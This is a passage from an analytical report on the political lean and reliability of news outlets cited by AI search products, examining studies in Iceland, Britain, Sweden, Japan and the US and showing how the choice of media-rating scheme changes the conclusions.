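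That change of 0.18 is three times the margin of error. The two runs were a few days apart, so the researchers can't tell whether the timing or the citation format caused the change. The +0.17 comes from one setup of Gemini and doesn't establish its lean in Iceland in general.

A single outlet can also dominate in a much larger news market. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, published an analysis of 100 news queries put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport, and IPPR ran them in October and November 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*). Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of the queries. IPPR analysed more than 2,500 links, counting only those in the text of an answer.

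| Product | Most-cited news outlet | Its share of news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | Guardian | 37% | 0% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |

The Guardian receives 37% of Gemini's links, so a change of 0.3 in its score alone would move Gemini's mean by 0.11.

The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 4% for the Telegraph, 3% for GB News, 1% for the Sun and none for the Daily Mail, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). The Guardian is on the left of the British press and the other four are on the right, but these figures don't measure political lean, because IPPR counted outlets and did not calculate a lean score. A score would also have to include Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times, which were ChatGPT's next most common sources.

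The smallest percentages are imprecise. IPPR reports in its headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC, but the difference is between about three answers that cited GB News and none that cited the BBC. The gap between the Guardian and the Telegraph is far too large to be due to chance, though it might be different for questions about politics alone.

The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and IPPR suggests that such deals help explain which outlets appear. The deal can't be the whole explanation, because the Guardian had an even larger share of the links in Google's Gemini.

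### Missing public broadcasters

The BBC tries to block AI companies' crawlers, which can affect whether AI products cite it. In IPPR's test, the BBC was absent from Google's Gemini but appeared in more than half of Google's AI Overviews. At the time, a British publisher could keep its articles out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but it could not do the same for AI Overviews. The queries for both products came from the same set, so the BBC's absence from Gemini probably has little to do with how relevant its articles were.

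Perplexity cited the BBC often even though the BBC blocks its crawlers and had threatened to sue the company. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity replied, according to Tobitt, that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they would too. An outlet's robots.txt file is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a product will cite it.

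Links to a large broadcaster near the political center can hide the lean of a product's other sources, much as links to Reuters and the Associated Press lowered OpenAI's left-leaning share. In Iceland, adding 50 links to RÚV, the number in the second run, would reduce the +0.17 to +0.10. A larger share of respondents (62%) considered RÚV politically independent than any other outlet. The study provides no evidence of a crawler block in this case, since the same search tool found RÚV's pages in the second run.

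### Foreign outlets and a party newspaper

When domestic outlets are missing, foreign ones may take their place. Cornelia Brantner, Michael Karlsson and Joanne Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Copilot favoured professional news sources but drew disproportionately on British and American ones, such as the Economist and the BBC, even when the questions were not in English. Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025) summarises the findings.

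The Swedish answers relied heavily on English-language sources, although the researchers sent their prompts from Sweden. The answers cited none of the country's major commercial news outlets, even though these outlets had covered the election. Copilot often cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations instead.

Brantner and colleagues attribute the gap to Swedish publishers blocking AI crawlers. That is plausible, but English articles about Taiwan also far outnumber Swedish ones, which may also contribute to the gap. Comparing Swedish outlets that blocked Copilot with similar ones that didn't would help separate the two explanations.

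Citation errors also complicate outlet counts. Almost 40% of Copilot's citations to professional news media were misattributed, contained factual errors, or both. A misattributed citation assigns one outlet's lean score to information from another.

In Japan, AI models cited a political party's own newspaper among their sources. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested AI voting advice in the last week of the campaign for the February 2026 Lower House election. They sent 36,300 prompts to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each prompt described a voter, usually with an opinion on one of 12 issues, and asked the model to search the web and recommend one of 11 parties.

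The Japanese Communist Party's website was among the five most-cited domains for every model that regularly gave links. It ranked second for GPT-5 Mini and for the version of Grok that searched only the web. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. Newspapers were the most common type in 48% of the web-only Grok's answers.

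The Japanese Communist Party's website is free to read and hosts its newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, which publishes news reports and signed editorials in the style of a commercial paper. Miyazaki and Hall asked the models to sort 30 web addresses into news media and public relations. The models nearly always recognised newspapers and broadcasters, but often labelled party pages as news too. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a Free Systems newsletter article, Hall treats this labelling of the Communist Party's site as a mistake. Miyazaki and Hall's paper is more cautious and accepts that Akahata is a borderline case because it looks and reads like a newspaper.

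The site is also hard to classify in studies of outlet lean, which usually reduce each link to its domain. They would record both a news report in Akahata and a page of the party's manifesto as jcp.or.jp. Classing the domain as a party website would leave out one of GPT-5 Mini's main sources, while classing it as a news outlet would count campaign material as journalism.

It is less clear that these sources caused the models' advice. Left-leaning opinions made all the models much more likely to recommend the Communist Party, even though at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, held the same position on each issue. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party's open website and to newspapers that block AI crawlers. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* goes further and states that the sources available to the models drive the results.

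The study's own tests without web search don't support such a strong conclusion. In March, left-leaning opinions raised GPT-5.4's rate of recommending the Communist Party by 56 percentage points with search and 60 without it. They raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate by 43 points with search and 42 without it. The effect was much weaker without search in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so retrieved pages may matter for some models. The others could have learned the association from training text, which may include Akahata.

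The effect of the newspapers' blocks is also uncertain. Japan's newspaper association said in 2025 that major newspaper sites had put up technical barriers, yet Grok's web-only version cited the business newspaper Nikkei more than any other domain.

### Why the scale has to be local

Issues don't always divide left and right the same way in every country. In Miyazaki and Hall's study, support for cutting Japan's consumption tax counts as left-leaning, though an American rater would probably associate tax cuts with the right. The parties that wanted to reduce the tax permanently or abolish it included the Communists and Social Democrats, but also the far-right Sanseito and the Conservative Party. A Japanese outlet's position on this tax would therefore be weak evidence of its overall lean, and applying MBFC's economic categories could put the outlet on the wrong side.

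The common US expectation that content from X leans right may not hold in other countries either. Letting Grok search X as well as the web moved its recommendations slightly towards smaller left-leaning parties. The radical-left Reiwa gained the most, at 1.9 percentage points.

Even a local left–right scale can miss the division that matters most. In Iceland, Útvarp Saga and the business paper Viðskiptablaðið both score +0.64 on the left–right scale, but Útvarp Saga's audience is much more nationalist than the population and Viðskiptablaðið's is more internationalist. For a vote about the EU, that difference is more relevant than left–right position. The researchers found that the cited outlets leaned right but averaged about the same as the population on the nationalist–internationalist scale.

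The same problem arises in Taiwan, where relations with China are a central division in politics. An American political lean score for the Economist doesn't measure the magazine's position on those relations.

National audience surveys solve part of this problem because they measure each outlet against the country's own population and can include whichever political division matters there. They work only for outlets that are included in the questionnaire and that enough respondents use. The Icelandic survey covered 11 outlets. A similar Swedish survey might produce reliable scores for Sweden's main newspapers but none for most of the sources Copilot cites on Taiwan.

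## How the choice of rating scheme changes the conclusion

OpenAI's models had the smallest left-leaning share of the three providers in Yang's data, largely because they often cited outlets that DomainDemo places in the center. AllSides puts several of those outlets on the left, so using its ratings instead would make the same citations look much more left-leaning. Reliability findings have a similar problem, as two research teams disagree about whether AI Overviews link to more or less credible sites than ordinary search does.

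### Re-scoring OpenAI's most-cited outlets

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* reports that the 20 news outlets OpenAI's models cited most received about 67% of the models' news citations. DomainDemo places none of the 20 on the right and five on the left: El País, The Atlantic, Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC, and Know Your Meme, a site about internet jokes. These five received 6.1% of all the models' news citations, or about 9% of those that went to the top 20.

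The table gives other ratings for the five most-cited outlets and three smaller ones. A dash means the outlet has no score under that scheme in the calculations below.

| Outlet | Share of OpenAI's news citations | DomainDemo | AllSides | MBFC |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 22.8% | Center | Center | Least Biased |
| Associated Press | 12.2% | Center | Lean Left | – |
| Financial Times | 7.0% | Center | Center | Least Biased |
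| Axios | 6.7% | Center | Lean Left | – |
| Time | 3.9% | Center | Lean Left | Left-Center |
| El País | 2.5% | Left | – | Left-Center |
| Guardian | 0.6% | Center | Left | – |
| Business Insider | 0.4% | Center | Lean Left | – |

Seven of these outlets have an AllSides rating in the table, and together they received 53.6% of OpenAI's news citations. DomainDemo puts all seven in the center, so none of those citations count as left-leaning. With AllSides ratings, 23.8 of the 53.6 percentage points count as left-leaning, or 44%.

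The left-leaning share of the top 20 would be far above DomainDemo's 9% however AllSides rated the other 13 outlets. It would be 35% if AllSides rated none of them as left-leaning and 56% if it rated all of them that way. The Associated Press (AP), Axios and Time account for nearly all of the difference, and the AP alone accounts for just over half.

The change could also make OpenAI look like the most left-leaning provider instead of the least. Suppose a researcher used AllSides ratings for the AP, Axios, Time, the Guardian, Business Insider, CNN and the New York Times wherever they appear in the three top-20 lists, and kept DomainDemo's labels for everything else. OpenAI's left-leaning share would rise from 14.5% to about 38%, Google's from 26.3% to about 28%, and Perplexity's from 23.6% to about 29%.

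A full re-scoring might reverse this again, because Google and Perplexity spread their citations over many more outlets, and AllSides may place some of those on the left too. Minici and colleagues also found OpenAI's model to the right of Google's using MBFC ratings. Even so, the order of the providers in Yang's data is less certain than it looks using DomainDemo ratings alone.

### Why raters disagree about the Associated Press

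In May 2026 a panel of six AllSides reviewers, two each from the left, center and right, reassessed the AP. The two left-leaning reviewers rated it Lean Left and the other four rated it Left. According to AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026), the new result moved the agency's weighted average from -3.02 to -2.93, just enough to change its rating from Left to Lean Left. The change doesn't affect a count that combines the two categories, but it would move 12% of OpenAI's news citations from Left to Lean Left in a five-category count.

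Six AllSides ratings of the AP since late 2024 range from -3.72 to -2.03. All are well outside the Center category, which ends at -0.99, so one unusual panel doesn't explain the disagreement with DomainDemo.

The reviewers based their judgement mainly on wording and story choice. They objected that AP reporters often describe Donald Trump as "venting" or "downplaying" instead of writing that he "said" something. One reviewer argued that the agency's deportation coverage focuses on people the government wrongly deported. A center reviewer and a right-leaning one pointed out that parts of the right share the AP's bias against Trump. Hostile coverage of Trump is therefore weaker evidence of left-wing politics than, for example, support for higher taxes would be.

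Ad Fontes also uses analysts from the left, center and right, but it rates the AP closer to the center than AllSides does. Ad Fontes Media's *AP* gives the agency a bias score of -2.59 on a scale from -42 to +42 and labels it "Middle". On a common scale from -1 to +1, the AP would score about -0.49 from AllSides and -0.06 from Ad Fontes, though this conversion is rough because the ends of the two scales don't mean the same thing. Still, Ad Fontes Media's *Media Bias Chart January 2026 flagship version unlicensed* (2026) describes the AP, Reuters and the BBC as minimally biased and puts them in the same part of the chart.

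Ad Fontes and AllSides may rate AP differently because Ad Fontes averages the scores of individual articles, and many AP articles are plain reports of events. AllSides' panel looks for patterns across the coverage, so a habit of choosing certain stories or verbs may count for more. Both schemes are editorial, so the difference between editorial and audience-based ratings can't explain the disagreement.

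MBFC's rubric makes it hard for tone alone to move a news agency out of the center, because policy positions count for much more than news reporting. If an agency promoted no policies and ran no editorials, even the most left-wing mark possible for its reporting would give it a score of only -1.5, which is still "Least Biased". It would become Left-Center only if reviewers decided that its stories promoted one side on economic or social issues.

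Media Bias Fact Check's *Reuters* rates the agency Least Biased, with a score of -0.5, and its *Financial Times* (2016), updated in 2024, gives that paper the same rating. Its *Time Magazine* (2016), also updated since, scores the magazine 4.75 out of 10 on the left side, up from 3.75 and just short of the Left category. El País is also on the left, so 18% of the citations to these four outlets count as left-leaning.

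That figure depends heavily on how MBFC rates the AP and Axios. The left-leaning share of OpenAI's six most-cited outlets would be 12% if MBFC placed both in the center and 46% if it placed both on the left.

The date of the ratings also matters. In September 2020, AllSides moved the AP's politics section to Lean Left but still rated the AP as a whole Center. AllSides (2023) moved Axios from Center to Lean Left after a survey and a panel review. With the older ratings for these two outlets, the left-leaning share of the seven outlets would be 9% instead of 44%, so a researcher who used an old copy of the ratings could reach a very different conclusion.

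### Why schemes that correlate can still disagree

Yang supports using DomainDemo by citing its high agreement with MBFC, AllSides and other ratings. But two schemes can rank outlets in nearly the same order and still place zero at different points on the political spectrum.

Suppose a second scheme gives every outlet its score from the first scheme plus a constant, *c*:

*s*′ = *s* + *c*

The two sets of scores have a correlation of exactly 1. If *c* is negative, though, every outlet is further left in the second scheme, and so is the average for any product. The difference between two products, A and B, stays the same because the constant cancels:

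(*M*ₐ + *c*) − (*M*ᵦ + *c*) = *M*ₐ − *M*ᵦ

Here *M*ₐ and *M*ᵦ are the products' mean scores under the first scheme. If the products are instead compared by shares based on fixed dividing lines, the choice of scheme can change the result. In this invented example, each product makes 100 citations, and the second scheme subtracts 0.10 from every score.

| Outlet | First scheme | Second scheme | Citations by A | Citations by B |
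|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Magazine | -0.45 | -0.55 | 10 | 30 |
| Newspaper | -0.25 | -0.35 | 50 | 10 |
| News agency | 0.00 | -0.10 | 30 | 40 |
| Broadcaster | +0.40 | +0.30 | 10 | 20 |

With Yang's dividing lines at -0.33 and +0.33, the results are:

| Result | A, first scheme | B, first scheme | A, second scheme | B, second scheme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left-leaning share | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
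| Right-leaning share | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean lean | -0.13 | -0.08 | -0.23 | -0.18 |

Under the first scheme, product A cites left-leaning outlets a third as often as product B. Under the second, it cites them more often than B, because the newspaper now falls on the other side of the cutoff for "left-leaning". A's mean rating is 0.05 to the left of B's under both schemes.

A site that made up the same fraction of each party's sharing would score about -0.16 on DomainDemo, so that score could reasonably be treated as the center instead of zero. Yang set the cutoffs for left and right 0.33 either side of zero. Measured from -0.16, they would have been at about -0.49 and +0.17, which would have moved some outlets from left to center and some from center to right.

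Multiplying every score by the same positive number also changes the size of the difference between two products' means but not which product is further left. Stretching the scale unevenly can change which is further left. Suppose product A splits its citations equally between outlets at -0.4 and +0.4, while B cites only an outlet at -0.1. A's mean is zero, to the right of B's. If another scheme moved the first outlet to -0.9 and left the others alone, the three outlets would stay in the same order and the rank correlation between the schemes would still be 1. But A's mean would be -0.25, to the left of B's.

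The disagreement over the AP is uneven in this way, because AllSides moves the AP to the left and leaves Reuters in the center. Comparing means instead of shares would reduce the effect but not remove it. If a scheme moved the AP 0.4 to the left on a scale from -1 to +1, OpenAI's mean would fall by about 0.05 and Perplexity's by less than 0.01, because the AP received 12.2% of OpenAI's news citations and 0.9% of Perplexity's.

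A correlation also gives every outlet the same weight, so the AP has little influence on the agreement between DomainDemo and AllSides, however often a product cites it. Checking the ten or so most-cited outlets one by one would catch a problem that a correlation over hundreds of outlets would miss.

A change in Reuters' rating would matter even more than a change in the AP's. If AllSides moved Reuters from Center to Lean Left, its left-leaning share of the seven outlets would rise from 44% to 87%. However, AllSides' *Reuters* reports high confidence in the Center rating. In a 2023 AllSides survey, members of the public who didn't know the source gave the agency an average of -0.73 on a scale from -9 to +9. Respondents on the right rated it Lean Left, but all other political groups rated it Center.

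### Foreign outlets in an American scheme

DomainDemo scores a foreign site by the politics of the Americans who shared it. An American who links to Le Monde probably reads French, and Americans who read French may lean Democratic for reasons unrelated to the newspaper. Yet foreign outlets account for most of the left-leaning citations in the three top-20 lists.

| Provider | Citations of left-leaning outlets in the top 20 | Of which foreign outlets | Foreign share |
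|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 6.1 points | 3.9 points | 64% |
| Google | 5.6 points | 4.6 points | 82% |
| Perplexity | 3.6 points | 2.8 points | 78% |

Without the foreign outlets, the only left-leaning outlets in OpenAI's top 20 are The Atlantic and Know Your Meme. For Google and Perplexity, the only one is PBS.

Labels based on an American audience can be sensible for foreign outlets. Media Bias Fact Check also rates the Spanish paper *El Pais* left of center, at -2.5, based on its story selection and editorials. The label is harder to defend for Sina, a Chinese web portal. DomainDemo places Sina on the left but two similar portals, Sohu and 163.com, in the center. The difference may reflect which Chinese-speaking Americans used Twitter, but it seems unlikely to reflect the portals' politics.

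Some foreign scores may also be imprecise because few people on the panel shared those sites. A site needed at least 50 Democrats and Republicans combined to share it before it received a score. If the panel had equal numbers of each, the score of a site at that minimum would have a margin of error of about ±0.28, nearly the distance from zero to Yang's dividing line.

Removing all foreign outlets would exclude Reuters, the Financial Times, the BBC and the Guardian, which are British and account for almost half of the citations in OpenAI's top 20. A less drastic option is to exclude only outlets that don't publish mainly in English. This would remove El País, Le Monde, RBC, Sohu and the Spanish sports paper AS, and lower the left-leaning share of OpenAI's top 20 from 9% to about 4%.

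A study of American politics could use only questions in English and report foreign outlets separately, but a study of users worldwide would need national ratings like the Icelandic ones.

### Whether AI Overviews use more credible sources

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search results did. Xu and colleagues found the reverse. Links in AI Overviews averaged 0.732 on the combined PC1 reliability score, compared with 0.611 for links on the rest of the first page.

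AI Overviews scored higher than the ordinary results in all 19 topics that Xu and colleagues studied, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the three topics with the least data. For politics, AI Overviews averaged 0.737 and the ordinary results 0.636. PC1 covered 60.4% of the links in AI Overviews and 48.6% of those on the first page, whereas MBFC covered only about a fifth of the domains in the earlier study by Aral and colleagues.

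The choice of measure may be one reason the conclusions differ. Aral and colleagues used MBFC's three credibility categories and combined "medium" with "low". Xu and colleagues argue that broad categories hide differences between the outlets inside them, and that a continuous score compares sources more precisely.

They tested this by repeating the comparison with three other measures: MBFC's rating of factual reporting, a set of ratings from Lasser and colleagues, and a method by Burdisso and colleagues that estimates a site's reliability from the links between news sites. For each comparison, they kept only the links that had scores on both PC1 and the other measure. A positive number favours AI Overviews.

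| Links scored by | Gap under PC1 | Gap under the other measure |
|---|---:|---:|
| PC1 and MBFC | +0.133 | +0.106 |
| PC1 and Lasser | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| PC1 and Burdisso | +0.005 | -0.007 (not significant) |

AI Overviews still score higher with MBFC's factual ratings, so using MBFC can't by itself explain the conflict. The PC1 column is more informative. All three rows use the same measure, but the gap almost disappears in the second and third, which differ from the first only in the set of links.

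The likely reason is social media, since platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit made up 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results but only 14.2% of those in AI Overviews, and PC1 gives Facebook a score of 0.407. The ordinary results average 0.608 across links rated by both PC1 and MBFC, but 0.827 across links rated by both PC1 and Lasser, which suggests that Lasser's list leaves out most of the social platforms. Among the remaining sites, AI Overviews and ordinary search link to almost equally reliable sources.

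Xu and colleagues also counted about 32 ordinary links per page, far more than the ten or so in a traditional list of results. When they looked only at the top of the page, the advantage of AI Overviews shrank and then reversed.

| Ordinary links included | AI Overviews | Ordinary results | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 | -0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | -0.017 |
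| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | -0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The AI Overview averages vary slightly because each row includes only searches with at least one scored link in both the AI Overview and the ordinary results. Weighting the links by position has a similar effect. The ordinary results are ahead by 0.016 if each link counts half as much as the one above it, but AI Overviews are ahead by 0.021 if each link counts 80% as much. People pay more attention to the top of the page, so the whole-page average probably exaggerates what a user gains from the AI Overview's sources.

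Aral and colleagues describe their ordinary results as the items on the first page that display a text snippet. That sounds more like the traditional ten links than a page with 32, which would bring the two studies' results much closer. Some difference would remain, because AI Overviews were still slightly ahead when Xu and colleagues counted the first ten.

Combining categories could explain the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of an AI Overview's sources are high-credibility and 30% medium, while ordinary search has 75% high and 25% low. If high counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and low as 0, the AI Overview averages 0.85 and ordinary search 0.75. If medium and low are instead combined as "low-credibility", the AI Overview has more such sources, 30% against 25%. The two methods can therefore rank the same sets of links in opposite orders. Aral and colleagues could check this by reporting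 their three categories separately.

The queries may also explain the gap. Nearly 90% of those in Aral and colleagues' study come from three question collections: Google's Natural Questions, Microsoft's MS MARCO and Quora. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, of which about half concerned sport and fewer than 8% were questions. A search for last night's game probably brings up far more social media posts than a question about how vaccines work. The gap appears in every topic, so the large number of sports searches can't explain it, but trending searches about health or science may still differ from ordinary questions about them.

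Location may matter too. Only about 1% of Aral and colleagues' data came from the United States, whereas Xu and colleagues ran all their searches from Virginia.

The date is the hardest explanation to test. Xu and colleagues started about four months after Aral and colleagues finished, and Google could have changed how it chooses sources in between. The links in AI Overviews also change quickly. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day and got an AI Overview both times, the two sets of links overlapped by only 16% on average. But changes in individual links don't necessarily change the average reliability, and no study has tracked that average across both periods with the same queries and measure.

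The evidence is strongest for the choice of which ordinary links to compare against, because changing that alone changes the result within a single dataset. AI Overviews link to far fewer social media pages than ordinary search does, but once social media is largely excluded from the comparison, their sources are about as reliable, so it is too broad to say that AI Overviews use more credible sources.

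### Claude's sources under two reliability ratings

A similar conflict appears within one study, *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. The outlets in Claude's lists scored slightly lower than those in Google News on MBFC's scale of factual reporting, but higher on Wikipedia's list of perennial sources. GPT-4o mini's outlets scored higher than Google News's on both, while Gemini's scored higher on Wikipedia's list and did not differ significantly on MBFC's scale.

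The MBFC result for Claude is weak, because its *p*-value of 0.047 wouldn't be significant after correcting for the three comparisons that Minici and colleagues made. The results using Wikipedia's list are much clearer, with *p*-values below 0.001 for all three models.

The two ratings also cover different links. Judging from the statistical tests, MBFC had factual ratings for about 86% of the 5,446 links, while Wikipedia's list covered about 56%. If MBFC gives middling marks to some official and advocacy sites in Claude's lists that Wikipedia's list omits, Claude could score lower on MBFC and higher on Wikipedia's list even if the two agree on every outlet they both rate. Minici and colleagues could test this as Xu and colleagues did, by comparing the ratings only on links that have both.

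One domain's score can also strongly affect a reliability figure. In Yang's data, 7.8% of Google's rated news citations went to low-quality outlets (those with a PC1 score below 0.5). More than half of these went to indiatimes.com, which hosts several sites, including the Times of India and the Economic Times. Scoring each newspaper separately could therefore change Google's result considerably.

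### Checks for a finding about lean

A lean finding is more convincing if it holds under two schemes of different types, such as one based on audiences and one on editorial judgement. Yang's finding that right-leaning outlets are scarce seems to hold under both, at least among the most-cited sources. DomainDemo rates none of the outlets in the three top-20 lists as right-leaning, and AllSides places none of the seven re-scored OpenAI outlets on the right. However, the size of the left-leaning share differs between the two schemes.

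Researchers should also report what share of citations each scheme covers. The seven AllSides ratings cover only 53.6% of OpenAI's news citations. The left-leaning share of all its news citations could therefore be from 24% to 70%, depending on how AllSides would rate the other outlets.

Comparing a result with a stated baseline, scored with the same ratings, helps show whether it is high or low. AllSides' *How Biased Is Bing News?* examined 177 articles from September 2025 and found that 72% came from outlets on the left, 22% from the center and 5% from the right. The AP was among the five most common sources, so DomainDemo would give Bing News a lower left-leaning share. Under AllSides ratings, the left-leaning share for OpenAI's seven outlets is 44%, lower than for Bing's news pages, but none of the seven is on the right. The comparison is loose because Bing's articles were top stories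 and US news, whereas the users in Yang's study asked about a wide range of topics.

The last check repeats the calculation without the news agencies, whose reports appear in many other outlets. The first column below uses nearly all of OpenAI's news citations, and the second uses only the seven outlets with AllSides ratings.

| Citations included | Left-leaning share, DomainDemo | Left-leaning share, AllSides |
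|---|---:|---:|
| All | 14.5% | 44% |
| Without Reuters | 19% | 77% |
| Without the AP | 17% | 28% |
| Without both | 22% | 62% |

Removing either Reuters or the AP raises the left-leaning share under DomainDemo. Under AllSides, removing Reuters raises the share but removing the AP lowers it, so a study needs to report the effect of removing each agency separately as well as both together.
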